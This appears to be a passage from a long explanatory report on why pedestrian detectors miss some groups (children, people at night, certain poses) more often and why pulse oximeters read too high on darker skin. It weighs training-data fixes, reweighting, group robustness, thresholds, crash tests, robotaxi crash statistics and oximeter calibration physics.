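With *p* = 0.5, a group that makes up 3 percent of the population should make up about 9 percent of the training data. The first few examples of a rare group improve the model so much that they are worth collecting even if the only goal is a better overall score. This result assumes that both groups have the same σ and *p*, which was often untrue of the real data sets.

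In the experiments, the average error hardly changed over a wide middle range of mixes, but the errors on the individual groups changed a lot. So a developer can often favor the worse-off group without giving up much overall accuracy.

### Causes other than rarity

**Size in the image.** A person's height in pixels is proportional to their real height divided by their distance from the camera. With a typical focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 1.7 m adult standing 20 m away is 85 pixels tall, and a 1.1 m child in the same spot is 55. The child covers about 42 percent as much of the image as the adult. An adult would have to stand 31 m away to appear as small, and a car has more time to respond at that distance.

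Li and colleagues compared the boxes around children with those around people whom all their detectors missed. Both kinds were small, never more than 400 pixels tall or 200 wide. This fits their view that size explains most of the children's high miss rate, but doesn't prove it, because they didn't compare children with adults of the same height in the image.

**Darkness.** Night images contain less information, which is noise in the statistical sense, but the differences between detectors show that noise is a small part of the problem. In the same night images, Faster R-CNN missed 7 percent of adults and ALFNet missed 65 percent. Most of the people ALFNet missed were therefore recognizable. (Li and colleagues didn't count false alarms, so Faster R-CNN may owe some of its low miss rate to drawing more boxes.)

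The training images are a likelier explanation. ALFNet, CSP and MGAN were trained on CityPersons, which has only daytime pictures, and their miss rates for adults rose by 22 to 39 points after dark, compared with 2 to 7 points for the four general detectors. Because the condition missing from the training data was night, the gap affects everyone who walks after dark.

**Hidden legs.** Something similar holds for people partly hidden by an obstacle. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that, at the same threshold, a hidden left ankle raised the miss rate by 6 points for Cascade R-CNN and by 33 for the larger YOLOv12 model. When a parked car hides part of a person, enough information usually remains for a detector that has learned to use it.

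**Inconsistent labels.** A detector learns to find what annotators marked. If they skip small or half-hidden people, training penalizes the detector for finding them. Labeling rules also differ between datasets; Wilson and colleagues note that boxes in BDD100K often include a person's umbrella or suitcase, while those in COCO generally don't. A detector trained on COCO can therefore find a person with a suitcase in BDD100K but fail a strict test of how closely its box overlaps the labeled one. If one group carries more luggage than another in the test images, this mismatch will look like a gap in detection between the groups.

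Using one threshold for everyone can miss people in groups that a system scores lower. Suppose a detector finds everyone but scores adults around 0.9 and children around 0.6. At a threshold of 0.5 it misses no one, but at 0.7 it misses every child. An oximeter alarm has the same weakness if the device reads higher in one group at the same true oxygen level.

With no confidence threshold, the larger YOLOv12 model missed 5.5 percent of the pedestrians in the European images, and at a threshold of 0.75 it missed 51.3 percent. In about nine out of ten of the misses at 0.75, the software had drawn an acceptable box around the person and then discarded it because its confidence score was too low. The gap in miss rates between people standing with their legs together and everyone else grew from 4.6 to 15.7 percentage points.

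### Does underrepresentation explain the pedestrian gaps?

If rarity were the main cause, detectors should miss rare groups most and common groups least. The pattern in the test images is different.

| Group | Share of labeled people | Compared with | Miss-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 2.9% | Adults | +20.1 points |
| Darker-skinned people | 22.5% | Lighter-skinned people | −0.4 |
| People seen from the side | 31.3% | People seen from behind (30.1%) | +6.3 |
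| People with straight arms | 74.7% | People with a bent elbow | +4.9 |

Only children fit the claim that detectors more often miss people who are underrepresented in training data. Lighter-skinned people outnumber darker-skinned people by more than three to one, but the detectors missed both groups at about the same rate. Li and colleagues first reported a large skin-tone gap in 2023, which would have supported the claim, but it disappeared in their revision.

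The other two rows fit the claim less well. Side views are slightly more common than back views, but detectors miss pedestrians seen from the side more often. Three-quarters of pedestrians have straight arms, and detectors miss them more often than the quarter with a bent elbow. The results for women also fit the claim poorly. Women slightly outnumber men in EuroCity's labeled night images, but seven of the eight detectors missed women significantly more often in those images.

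These shares describe the test images, but detectors learn from the training images. The two sets probably resemble each other when both come from ordinary streets, and straight arms are very unlikely to be rare in any large collection of pedestrians. The inference is weaker for skin tone, because nobody labeled it in the images that most of these detectors learned from.

Li and colleagues ran a check that they describe as a test of data imbalance. They kept all the children in the test images, randomly removed up to 80 percent of the adults, and found that the gap stayed about the same. Because they removed the adults after training was over, the check shows that their estimate of the gap is stable, but not whether a detector trained on more children would miss fewer of them.

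Training data may affect how much more often detection systems miss children than adults. In *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, Brandao grouped 33 detection methods by the images used to train them. The miss rate for children was higher than for adults by an average of 4 percentage points for the 21 methods trained only on INRIA photographs, and by 10 points for the six trained on both INRIA and Caltech images. Two methods trained on an extended INRIA set missed children less often than adults. This is weak evidence, because the groups of methods also differed in other ways and all the figures are based on about 41 children.

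Brandao tried to control for size by comparing only people who were near the camera and mostly unobstructed, and still found the gap. But nearby children are still shorter than nearby adults. Brandao lists rarity, small size and varied posture (children run, sit and bend down more) as possible causes and doesn't choose between them.

The labels that Li and colleagues published would allow a better test. Researchers could group children and adults by their height in pixels and compare miss rates within each group. With 591 children split equally into four groups, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points per group, small enough to tell whether a 20-point gap remains. If the gap disappears, a sharper camera will help more than adding pictures of children to the training data. If it remains, the training data is the most likely cause.

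### Collecting more of the missed group

Collecting new data is the natural way to reduce variance, and it has worked. Rolf and colleagues recount that after a 2018 audit found high error rates for certain groups in commercial face analysis, companies collected more images of those groups. Error rates for those groups then fell, often along with the overall error rate.

Adding data from an underrepresented group doesn't always help, however. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) further trained models that had already learned a task, using datasets of fixed size and varying one group's share from 0 to 100 percent. A model that reads chest X-rays did equally well on older patients whether all the added images came from them or none did. A model that classifies skin lesions was almost 10 percent less accurate on images from one source when its further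 training included none of them.

How differently the model represented the groups internally predicted which groups would benefit from extra examples, while rarity and poor initial performance did not. A neural network converts each image into a list of numbers before producing an answer. If two groups' images have the same correct answer but produce different lists, the model needs examples of both groups. If the lists are similar, the model can apply what it learns from one group to the other, so extra examples of either add little.

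In a toy experiment, Alloula and colleagues trained a network to tell odd digits from even ones, using red and green digits. Further training on only red digits left it just as good at green ones, because color doesn't affect whether a digit is odd or even. Further training on only the digits 5 to 9 made it worse at 0 to 4.

They then used the measure to make predictions about two large X-ray models. Balancing the data by type of image, such as the angle of the X-ray, raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points, while balancing by sex or race did almost nothing. All these tasks were classification, so it is unclear whether the measure works for detectors. But it takes little compute, so a carmaker could try it on images of children and adults before paying for new ones. The effects were up to ten times larger when the researchers trained models from scratch, so the mix of data matters more at that stage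 than in later adjustments.

Changing the training data to help underserved groups has had mixed results. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) used intensive care data to test two common rules for helping a target group: add data from the source with the highest proportion of that group, or from the source with the most patients from that group. Neither rule reliably improved results for the group. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) chose the training mix to maximize accuracy with every group counted equally. This also raised accuracy for the worst-off group and tended to shrink the gap.

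For pedestrians, the nearest thing to a direct test is the extra training that Khoshkdahan and colleagues gave the smaller YOLOv12 model. They trained it further on CityPersons, which added pedestrians in general rather than one missed group. The published gaps and group sizes imply these miss rates at a threshold of 0.75:

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Legs together | 70% | 61% |
| Other leg positions | 57% | 54% |
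| Seen from the side | 66% | 63% |
| Seen from behind | 58% | 52% |

The extra training helped the detector most with people whose legs were together, and their gap roughly halved. It also helped a little with people seen from the side, but their gap grew from 7.7 to 11.5 points because detection improved more for people seen from behind. At a threshold of 0.25, the miss rate for people seen from the side rose from about 21 to 27 percent. Across all pedestrians, the extra training lowered the miss rate from 62 to 57 percent at a threshold of 0.75, but raised it from 20 to 23 percent at 0.25. Retraining changed the effect of a given threshold, so anyone who retrains a detector needs to choose the threshold again.

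Brandao points out that street images with recognizable people raise privacy problems and that some countries may restrict photographing children, which would make pictures of children harder to collect.

### Reweighting

A developer who can't get more data can give the existing examples more weight in training. Counting each child's loss ten times gives children ten times as much influence on the average loss that training minimizes. This corrects a poor trade-off between accuracy on children and accuracy on everyone else, but it adds no information. Weighting forty children as if they were four hundred doesn't give the model any new examples to learn from.

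Wilson and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on BDD100K with increasing weight on darker-skinned people, repeating the training ten times for each weight. The scores are average precision under the strict overlap rule.

| Weight | Lighter skin | Darker skin | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8 | 53.5 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 60.8 | 55.7 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 63.4 | 58.3 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 63.0 | 57.3 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 62.1 | 56.3 | 5.8 |

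A weight of 3 raised the score for darker-skinned people by almost 5 points and the score for lighter-skinned people by nearly 4, so the gap between them narrowed only slightly. The extra weight may simply have shifted training toward large, clearly visible people of any skin tone, at the expense of the other things the detector was learning to detect. The test set had only 100 darker-skinned people, so the exact figures are not very reliable.

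The opposite can happen as well, with a gap that closes while one group loses. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, studied a widely used scheme for systems that predict whether a person has a condition. It gives each person the weight

(group's share × condition's share) / (share of people with both).

The same rule applies to people without the condition, so after weighting the condition appears equally common in every group. In the simulation, the minority made up a fifth of the population, and 13.5 percent of them had the condition, compared with 10 percent of the majority. Each minority patient with the condition counts as 0.79 of a person and each majority patient with it as 1.07. As a result, the model underestimates how common the condition is in the minority.

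The gap between the two miss rates shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1, but about three-quarters of that reduction came from missing more people in the minority. The minority's miss rate rose from 30.7 to 36.8 percent, which meant 82 more people missed for every 10,000 members, while the majority's fell only from 41.0 to 38.9 percent. Overall accuracy changed by less than a tenth of a point, so a pooled figure would not have shown these changes.

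When the condition was rarer in the minority, at 7 percent, the same reweighting scheme lowered the minority's miss rate by 11.2 points, as its users hope it will, and raised the majority's by 2.0. The direction of the effect depends on which group has more recorded cases, and those records can be wrong. If doctors test a minority less often, its cases are undercounted, and Ionescu and colleagues note that reweighting may then correct an error in the data.

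### Training for the worst-off group

Ordinary training tolerates a high loss in one group if the average is low, as *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) points out. *Group distributionally robust optimization*, or group DRO, replaces the average with the worst case. It looks for the model that minimizes

the largest of (loss on A, loss on B, …).

For the one-template detector, this gives *h* = 140 cm, where the error is equally large for adults and children. The error falls by 28 cm for children and rises by the same amount for adults. A flexible model can often do better by learning to handle the worst-off group without losing accuracy on the others.

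Group DRO can greatly improve accuracy for the worst-off group. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) reports an experiment in which the training and test data differed. In the worst-off group, a model trained the ordinary way classified only 8 percent of cases correctly, while one trained with group DRO classified 56 percent correctly. The gap between the best and worst groups fell from over 90 points to 26. The task was ordinary classification, though, and few detectors start as low as 8 percent.

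Rolf and colleagues compared group DRO with reweighting on two sets of images. Group DRO reduced group errors more, and sometimes lowered the average error too. Both methods helped most when a group had almost no training examples, but starting with a well-chosen mix of data helped more than either.

Group DRO has three practical limits. First, it requires a group label for every training example, and ordinary street images don't come with people's ages. Second, if a group's loss is high because its members appear as only a few dark pixels, training will keep focusing on errors that can't be fixed and may reduce accuracy for other groups without helping this one. Third, gains for the worst-off group in training may not carry over to the same group elsewhere. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), one competing method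 did very well on the worst-off group in a set of face photographs, then lost about 35 percent of that accuracy when the group's composition changed. A detector trained on children in summer clothes might similarly become less accurate in winter.

### Lower thresholds

Lowering the threshold needs no new data, and it helps people whom the detector found but scored low. For the larger YOLOv12 model, lowering it from 0.75 to 0.25 would cut the miss rate for people with their legs together from about 61 to 26 percent. That drop matters more for safety than the change in the gap, which would narrow only from 15.7 to 12.1 points because everyone else would gain nearly as much.

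Lowering the detection threshold also causes more false alarms, and Khoshkdahan and colleagues didn't report how many each threshold produced. A rough calculation shows why carmakers worry about them. If a camera records ten frames a second and the detector marks a nonexistent person in one frame out of 10,000, a false alarm occurs about every 17 minutes of driving. At one frame in 1,000, one occurs every 100 seconds. Requiring the person to appear in several frames in a row removes many of these false alarms, but it delays braking and discards some weak, intermittent detections of real people.

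Ionescu and colleagues suggest separate detection thresholds for each group as an alternative to reweighting. A car's software can't determine a pedestrian's age before detecting them, but it can measure the height of each candidate box. A lower threshold for small boxes near the car's path would make the software more likely to detect children, without having to identify them as children. It would also make the software mistake more posts and trash cans for pedestrians, and a developer would have to measure that increase before using the lower threshold.

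### Synthetic images and other sensors

Computer-generated street scenes could supply as many images of children as a developer wants, in any light and posture, without photographing anyone's child. Like additional real images, they would address the rarity of children in training data. Li and colleagues recommend generating images that vary in brightness and contrast. They didn't test the idea, however, and they refused to use artificial images in their own experiments because such images can look unnatural. A detector trained on unnatural-looking images of children may become good at finding children only in images like those. Synthetic scenes would still be useful for diagnosis. A developer could put a child and an adult in the same place, scale them to the same height in pixels, and check whether the detector still treats them differently.

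Training on more pictures, real or artificial, cannot restore information that the camera never captured. Capturing it requires better measurement, which Chen and colleagues also recommend when groups differ in noise. A lens with twice the focal length would make the child at 20 m 110 pixels tall instead of 55, but it would cover a narrower part of the street. Thermal cameras and lidar don't depend on daylight, so they could help everyone at night. A second sensor reduces misses most when it fails on different people from the first. If a camera and a lidar detector each miss 26 percent of children, the two together would miss about 7 percent if their failures were unrelated, but still 26 percent if both fail on the same small, distant children.

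## Do missed detections lead to more injuries in some groups?

Nobody appears to have measured whether missed detections injure more people in one group than in another. Detectors' miss rates come from single images, but a car can miss someone in one image and still detect them early enough to stop. Children are the group most likely to suffer more injuries, because their small size delays detection and they sometimes run out from behind parked cars. Waymo's driverless taxis have far fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do, but too few to compare groups.

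### From one frame to many

At ten frames a second, a car has five chances to find someone in half a second. If the detector misses a person in any one frame with probability *p*, and misses in different frames are unrelated, then

chance of missing them in all *n* frames = *p*<sup>*n*</sup>.

The eight detectors that Li and colleagues tested missed about 44 percent of children and 24 percent of adults. If errors were independent from frame to frame, the detectors would miss 1.6 percent of children and 0.08 percent of adults in all of five frames. The gap would shrink from 20 percentage points to about 1.5, but the detectors would miss children 20 times as often as adults, up from about twice as often.

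But misses in neighboring frames are usually related. A tenth of a second later, the child is still small, in the same light and behind the same parked car. Suppose lasting causes like these make a detector miss the same 20 percent of children and 10 percent of adults in every frame, and its other misses are random. Its single-frame miss rates can be 44 percent for children and 24 percent for adults, but extra frames remove only the random misses.

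The car's tracking software may also wait for several detections of the same person before braking, to avoid false alarms. The table shows how much these assumptions matter.

| Assumption | Frames | Children missed | Adults missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single image | 1 | 44% | 24% |
| Unrelated misses, one detection is enough | 5 | 1.6% | 0.08% |
| Unrelated misses, car needs three detections | 5 | 39% | 9% |
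| Unrelated misses, car needs three detections | 10 | 2.4% | 0.03% |
| Some lasting causes, one detection is enough | 5 | 20% | 10% |
| Some lasting causes, one detection is enough | 10 | 20% | 10% |

In the third row, the gap between children and adults is wider than in single images. Using a full second of frames nearly closes the gap, but a car at 25 mph travels 11 meters in that second. Adding radar or lidar helps in the same way and has the same limits.

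Still images can't show which row is closest to the truth. Researchers would have to run detectors on video and record how long each miss lasts.

### What a late detection costs

Some lasting causes end as the car gets closer. A distant child grows in the image until the detector finds them, so the miss becomes a late detection. Whether the car still stops in time depends on its speed *v*, the delay *t* between detection and full braking, and the deceleration *a*:

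stopping distance = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*).

A car traveling at 25 mph (11.2 meters per second) on a dry road needs 14.5 meters to stop if it brakes hard, at 7 meters per second squared, after a half-second delay. It covers 5.6 meters during the delay and 8.9 meters while braking. If someone steps out 15 meters ahead and the software detects them at once, the car stops half a meter short of them.

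| Detection late by | Distance lost | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | No impact |
| 0.1 s | 1.1 m | 7 mph |
| 0.3 s | 3.4 m | 14 mph |
| 0.5 s | 5.6 m | 19 mph |
| 0.8 s | 8.9 m | 24 mph |

The first tenth of a second of delay in braking adds the most to impact speed, because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last few meters. One missed frame can therefore matter if the person appears at the edge of the stopping distance, but it makes no difference if they appear 40 meters ahead.

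A child's smaller size has a similar effect. Suppose a detector reliably finds people once they are 50 pixels tall in the image. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, it finds a 1.7 m adult at 34 meters and a 1.1 m child at 22 meters. At 25 mph, the car can stop in time for both. At 37 mph, it needs about 28 meters to stop, so it stops for the adult but hits the child at roughly 20 mph. The same gap in miss rates could therefore cause no extra injuries to children on a slow street but serious ones on a faster road.

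### Tests of cars on sale

A track test with a dummy tests the whole system, from the sensor to the brakes. For *Automatic Emergency Braking with Pedestrian Detection* (2019), the American motoring club AAA tested a Chevrolet Malibu, a Honda Accord, a Tesla Model 3 and a Toyota Camry. In daylight at 20 mph, the cars hit a child dummy in 89 percent of runs and an adult dummy in 60 percent. At 30 mph, they never avoided the child, and only one car avoided the adult, in two of its five runs.

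Those figures don't show that the cars were worse at detecting children. The child dummy darted out from between two parked cars, while the adult dummy crossed the open road, so the cars had less time to react to the child. To compare how well the cars detect children and adults, testers would have to send an adult dummy out from between the same parked cars.

IIHS also uses a child dummy that runs out from behind two parked cars, but only in its daytime test. Of the 23 vehicles in IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022), 19 had one of the top two daytime ratings. However, the rating combines several scenarios and doesn't give a separate result for the child.

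At night, only 11 of the 23 vehicles earned one of the top two ratings, and four earned no credit. IIHS ran the night test with less than 1 lux of surrounding light, about as much as a full moon gives. It used only adult dummies because few child pedestrians die at night. That is a reasonable way to set priorities, but the research detectors missed children at night more often than any other group.

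Automatic braking for pedestrians at night has since improved. When AAA repeated its 2019 night test at 25 mph for *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025), the cars avoided the dummy in 60 percent of runs, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving*, compared with none in 2019. AAA used only an adult dummy this time, so the results don't show whether children benefited equally.

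Clothing has had a surprising effect on automatic braking for pedestrians at night. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) drove three 2023 vehicle models at 25 mph toward an adult mannequin crossing the road. The mannequin wore black, white, black with a reflective jacket, or black with reflective strips placed to highlight a walking person's movement. They also set the light on the crosswalk to 0, 10 or 20 lux.

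The Subaru Forester hit the mannequin in 2 percent of trials, the Honda CR-V in 84 percent and the Mazda CX-5 in 88 percent. The Honda and the Mazda didn't slow at all when the mannequin wore reflective strips. But with low beams and no street lighting, the Mazda cut its speed by 30 percent for the mannequin in plain black.

The standard IIHS test would not have revealed this problem because its dummies wear black shirts and blue pants, as AutoInformed's *High visibility clothing thwarts crash avoidance systems* notes. The CR-V had earned the second-highest rating in the night version of that test. AAA later tested high-visibility clothing too, and the clothing's effect at night ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. Some production cars may therefore protect road workers and tow-truck drivers less, and the evidence for this is more direct than for any group defined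 by age or skin tone.

Automatic braking for pedestrians also prevents crashes on real roads. In *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk*, Cicchino (2022) compared cars with and without the feature among models on which it was optional. Equipped cars had 27 percent fewer pedestrian crashes and 30 percent fewer pedestrian crashes with injuries, according to IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022). The feature made no difference at night on roads without streetlights. People who often walk on unlit roads therefore got less protection from it, even if the software detected everyone there equally badly.

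### Do commercial cars share the research detectors' flaws?

Jie Zhang, a co-author of the study by Li and colleagues, has argued that they do. In King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023), Zhang acknowledged that carmakers don't release details of their detection software, but said they usually build it on the same open-source systems that the study tested. Zhang was therefore "quite sure" that it had the same problems.

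For children, the argument is plausible even if carmakers write all their own software, because children look small in any camera's images and are rare in ordinary street scenes. Internal safety documents from Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, also offer some evidence. The Intercept obtained them in 2023, and according to InsideEVs' *Cruise's Troubles Continue*, the documents described trouble recognizing children in some situations and a risk that the cars would not take extra care around them.

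Better detection alone would not have prevented the best-known incident in those documents, though. The Daily Beast's *Cruise Kept Driverless Cars on the Road Despite Issues Detecting Children* reports that a Cruise car on a test drive recognized a child-sized dummy and still hit it at 28 mph.

Several facts count against Zhang's certainty. Production systems differ greatly, and in tests with the same mannequin at the same speed, the Forester almost always stopped while the CX-5 almost always hit it. Three Volkswagen models in the 2022 IIHS ratings relied on radar alone, so their braking could not have used an open-source image detector. Even the eight research detectors differed widely, and a carmaker that started from one would have retrained it on its own images.

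Zhang's claim about skin tone also predates the revision in which the skin tone gap almost disappeared. If commercial detectors do behave like the ones in the study, they should miss lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people at about the same rate.

Zhang may well be right about children, but the evidence isn't strong enough to be quite sure. Testers could check without seeing any carmaker's code by dressing child and adult dummies in the same clothes, having them cross at the same place and speed, and measuring how far from each dummy the cars start to brake.

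### Robotaxi crashes

The largest set of crash results for self-driving cars comes from Waymo. Its taxis drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They had 7 crashes that involved a pedestrian and injured someone. Waymo estimates that average human drivers would have had 93 such crashes over the same distance in the same areas, which makes the estimated reduction 93 percent.

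The estimate of 93 crashes depends on some assumptions. Waymo started from police-reported crashes and adjusted for where in each city its cars drive most. It also raised the figure because NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that increase, the estimate would be about 63 crashes, and the reduction would still be 89 percent. The comparison group also includes drunk and distracted drivers, and the taxis drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), but none of these factors comes close to accounting for the reduction.

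But seven crashes are too few to compare groups. Suppose children would have been involved in 9 of the 93 crashes with human drivers, and were involved in 4 of Waymo's 7. The taxis would then have cut crashes with children by 56 percent and with other pedestrians by 96 percent, but the overall reduction would still be 93 percent.

The total does limit how badly a large group can have fared. If a group accounts for a fifth of the pedestrian crashes expected of human drivers, that is about 19 crashes. Waymo had at most 7 with that group, a reduction of at least 62 percent. Seven is a small number, so the low count could be partly due to chance. But even if the true rate were twice as high, at the top of the usual margin of error, the group would have about 23 percent fewer crashes than with human drivers. A group can therefore be protected less than others and still be much safer than it was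 with human drivers. The total doesn't provide the same assurance for a very small group, such as wheelchair users.

### The collision in Santa Monica

One of Waymo's crashes with a child has led to two federal investigations. On January 23, 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, at about 8:30 on a clear morning. According to preliminary findings in the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the girl got out of the last of five cars waiting at a stop sign, then crossed quickly between that car and a large SUV in front of it. The Waymo was traveling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone. She had minor injuries.

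According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the software detected a pedestrian as soon as she began to emerge, and the car slowed to under 6 mph before hitting her. In Waymo's computer model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If both braked at 7 meters per second squared, the car must have started braking about 0.3 seconds sooner than the simulated driver.

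If Waymo's account is right, this collision was not caused by a missed detection. But the comparison with a human driver starts when the child appeared, with the car already going 17 mph, and a careful driver might have gone slower past a school at drop-off time. NHTSA is investigating whether the car drove with appropriate care, given the time of day and the children nearby (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026).

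Two other NHTSA inquiries from late 2026 concern how vehicles behave near children. In November, the agency opened a query into how 2,895 Waymo vehicles act around school buses, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). A month earlier, it had begun reviewing a petition, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), which accuses Tesla's robotaxis of speeding in school zones and lists no crashes. Neither inquiry is about failing to recognize a child, but a robotaxi that detects every child can still put children at greater risk than adults if it drives too fast where they are likely to run out.

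### What data would show an injury gap

Crash records contain some of the information needed to answer this question. NHTSA's Fatality Analysis Reporting System, a national file of fatal crashes, records the age and sex of the people killed and usually their race, and it has a code for pedestrians in wheelchairs. It doesn't record skin tone, and race is a crude substitute because skin tone varies widely within every racial group.

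Reports on automated vehicles are less detailed. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA under the Standing General Order, but Waymo notes that these reports give only the worst injury in each crash, not how many people were hurt. One such report, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, describes a cyclist's injuries and trip to the hospital but not the cyclist's age, skin tone or any disability. In that crash, another car hit the cyclist, whose bicycle then slid into a stationary Waymo. A count of crashes by group would include many that, like this one, had nothing to do with the software's detection.

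A difference in pedestrian deaths between groups doesn't by itself show that missed detections are the cause. In the United States, Black and Native American pedestrians die at higher rates than white pedestrians, and did so long before cars had pedestrian detection. People in some neighborhoods walk more, and along darker roads with faster traffic. Older people are more likely to die from the same impact. A study has to separate these causes from the effect of automatic braking.

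Researchers could do that by applying Cicchino's method to each group separately. The figures in this invented example are pedestrian crashes over the same amount of driving.

| | Cars without pedestrian braking | Cars with it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 100 | 70 | 30% |
| Group B | 200 | 170 | 15% |

Cars with the feature hit people in group B 2.4 times as often as people in group A, but most of that difference existed without the feature. Researchers can measure the gap in protection by comparing how much the feature reduces crashes in each group, because group B's other risks are present whether or not a car has it. A study would need about 3,400 crashes, split roughly equally between the groups, to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a 30 percent reduction from a 15 percent one. American drivers injured more than 68,000 pedestrians in 2023, so a study of large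 groups could find enough crashes. Researchers would need each pedestrian's age or race and each car's identification number, which can show whether the car had the feature.

Even then, a smaller reduction for one group could come from darker roads or higher speeds rather than from the detector. Robotaxi companies could measure detection directly, because their cars record far more pedestrians than they hit. Annotators could label the people recorded by apparent age, skin tone and use of a mobility aid, and mark when each person first came into view. The company could then compare how long its software took to detect people in each group. If it took 0.3 seconds longer to detect children, the company could find the delay from a few thousand recordings, years before it showed up in injury figures.

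## Why do pulse oximeters read too high on darker skin?

A pulse oximeter converts its light measurement into an oxygen percentage using a curve that the manufacturer fitted to volunteers, most of them light-skinned. Melanin, the pigment in skin, slightly changes the measurement, so the curve tends to give readings that are too high for people with darker skin. This usually raises the reading by only a percentage point or two, but near an alarm limit it can more than double the share of low-oxygen patients the device misses.

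Researchers know far more about this error than about missed pedestrians, because they can check any reading against a sample of arterial blood. A laboratory machine called a co-oximeter measures the sample's true oxygen saturation (SaO2), the percentage of its hemoglobin that carries oxygen. The pulse oximeter's estimate of this value is SpO2. The error of a reading is SpO2 minus SaO2, and a device's bias is its average error over many readings. The difference between two groups' biases is the *differential bias*.

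### Two colors of light and a pulse

Blood darkens as it loses oxygen. Hemoglobin without oxygen absorbs much more red light than hemoglobin with oxygen, but less infrared light. An oximeter shines both kinds of light through the finger from two light-emitting diodes (LEDs), usually at about 660 nanometers (red) and 940 or 880 nanometers (infrared). A sensor on the other side measures how much of each gets through.

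Skin, bone and the blood in veins absorb most of the oximeter's light, by amounts that vary from person to person. In the 1970s the Japanese engineer Takuo Aoyagi found a way to isolate the light absorbed by arterial blood, as Bickler and Tremper (2022) recount in *The Pulse Oximeter Is Amazing, but Not Perfect*. Each heartbeat pushes a little more arterial blood into the finger, which slightly dims the light passing through. If nothing else in the finger pulses, that dimming comes from arterial blood alone.

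For each color, the device divides the pulsing part of the signal (AC) by the steady part (DC). It then divides the red result by the infrared one:

R = (AC<sub>red</sub> / DC<sub>red</sub>) / (AC<sub>infrared</sub> / DC<sub>infrared</sub>).

Engineers call R the *ratio of ratios*. It is low when blood carries a lot of oxygen, because oxygen-rich blood absorbs little red light, and it rises as the oxygen level falls.

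Physics alone can't convert R into an exact saturation, because tissue scatters light and the two colors travel different distances through it. Manufacturers therefore calibrate the device by experiment. Healthy volunteers breathe air with less and less oxygen, their saturation settles at one level after another, and a technician draws arterial blood at each level. The manufacturer then fits a curve to the pairs of R and SaO2. The simplest is a straight line,

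SpO2 = C<sub>1</sub> − C<sub>2</sub> × R.

A common textbook version of the curve sets C<sub>1</sub> to 110 and C<sub>2</sub> to 25, so an R of 1.0 gives 85 percent and an R of 0.8 gives 90 percent. Every device of a given model uses the same curve for every patient. Manufacturers keep their curves secret.

### Where pigment gets in

In theory, skin color shouldn't affect the reading. Melanin sits in the outer layer of the skin and doesn't pulse, so it dims the pulsing and steady parts of the signal by the same proportion. Suppose the red signal pulses by 13 units on a steady level of 2,000, and the infrared by 20 units on 2,000. Then R is 0.0065 / 0.010 = 0.65. If melanin blocks half the red light and none of the infrared, the red signal pulses by 6.5 units on a steady level of 1,000, and R is still 0.65.

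*Pulse oximeter bench tests under different simulated skin tones* (Narayana Swamy, He and colleagues, 2024) checked this with real devices by placing filters of synthetic melanin between a signal simulator and a range of home and hospital oximeters. The readings stayed constant with every filter, except that two hospital devices gave no reading through the darkest one. The tests didn't reproduce the overestimation that doctors find in patients.

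But the simulator contained no blood. It imitated a pulse by varying the brightness of its lamps, so every wavelength in the red light brightened and dimmed by the same fraction. In a finger, the fraction differs between wavelengths, and the leading explanation of the error depends on that difference.

As Benner, Goel and Rea (2026) explain in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, an LED emits a band of wavelengths, typically more than 20 nanometers wide. Melanin absorbs the shorter wavelengths in that band more strongly, so the light that gets through has a slightly longer average wavelength. Hemoglobin without oxygen absorbs less at those longer wavelengths. The red pulse therefore shrinks, R falls, and the curve converts the lower R into a higher saturation.

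An invented example, with exaggerated numbers, shows the arithmetic. A red LED emits equal amounts of light at 650 and 670 nanometers. Each heartbeat dims the first by 1.2 percent and the second by 0.8 percent, an average of 1.0 percent. The infrared dims by 1.25 percent, so R is 0.80 and the textbook line gives a reading of 90. Now add a layer of melanin that lets through 40 percent of the shorter wavelength and 60 percent of the longer. The red light that reaches the sensor dims by

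0.4 × 1.2% + 0.6 × 0.8% = 0.96%.

R falls to 0.768 and the reading rises to 90.8, although the blood is the same.

In *Broad-linewidth sources result in a skin-tone bias in noninvasive optical measurement*, Blaney and Fantini (2026) simulated the effect in a model finger. The relation between R and saturation changed with the amount of melanin when the light came from LEDs, but not when it came from ideal lasers, which emit one wavelength. The error grew as oxygen saturation fell and as the LED's band of wavelengths widened. Most of their examples use a 50-nanometer band, which is at the wide end for oximeters, so the error from this cause should be smaller in many devices.

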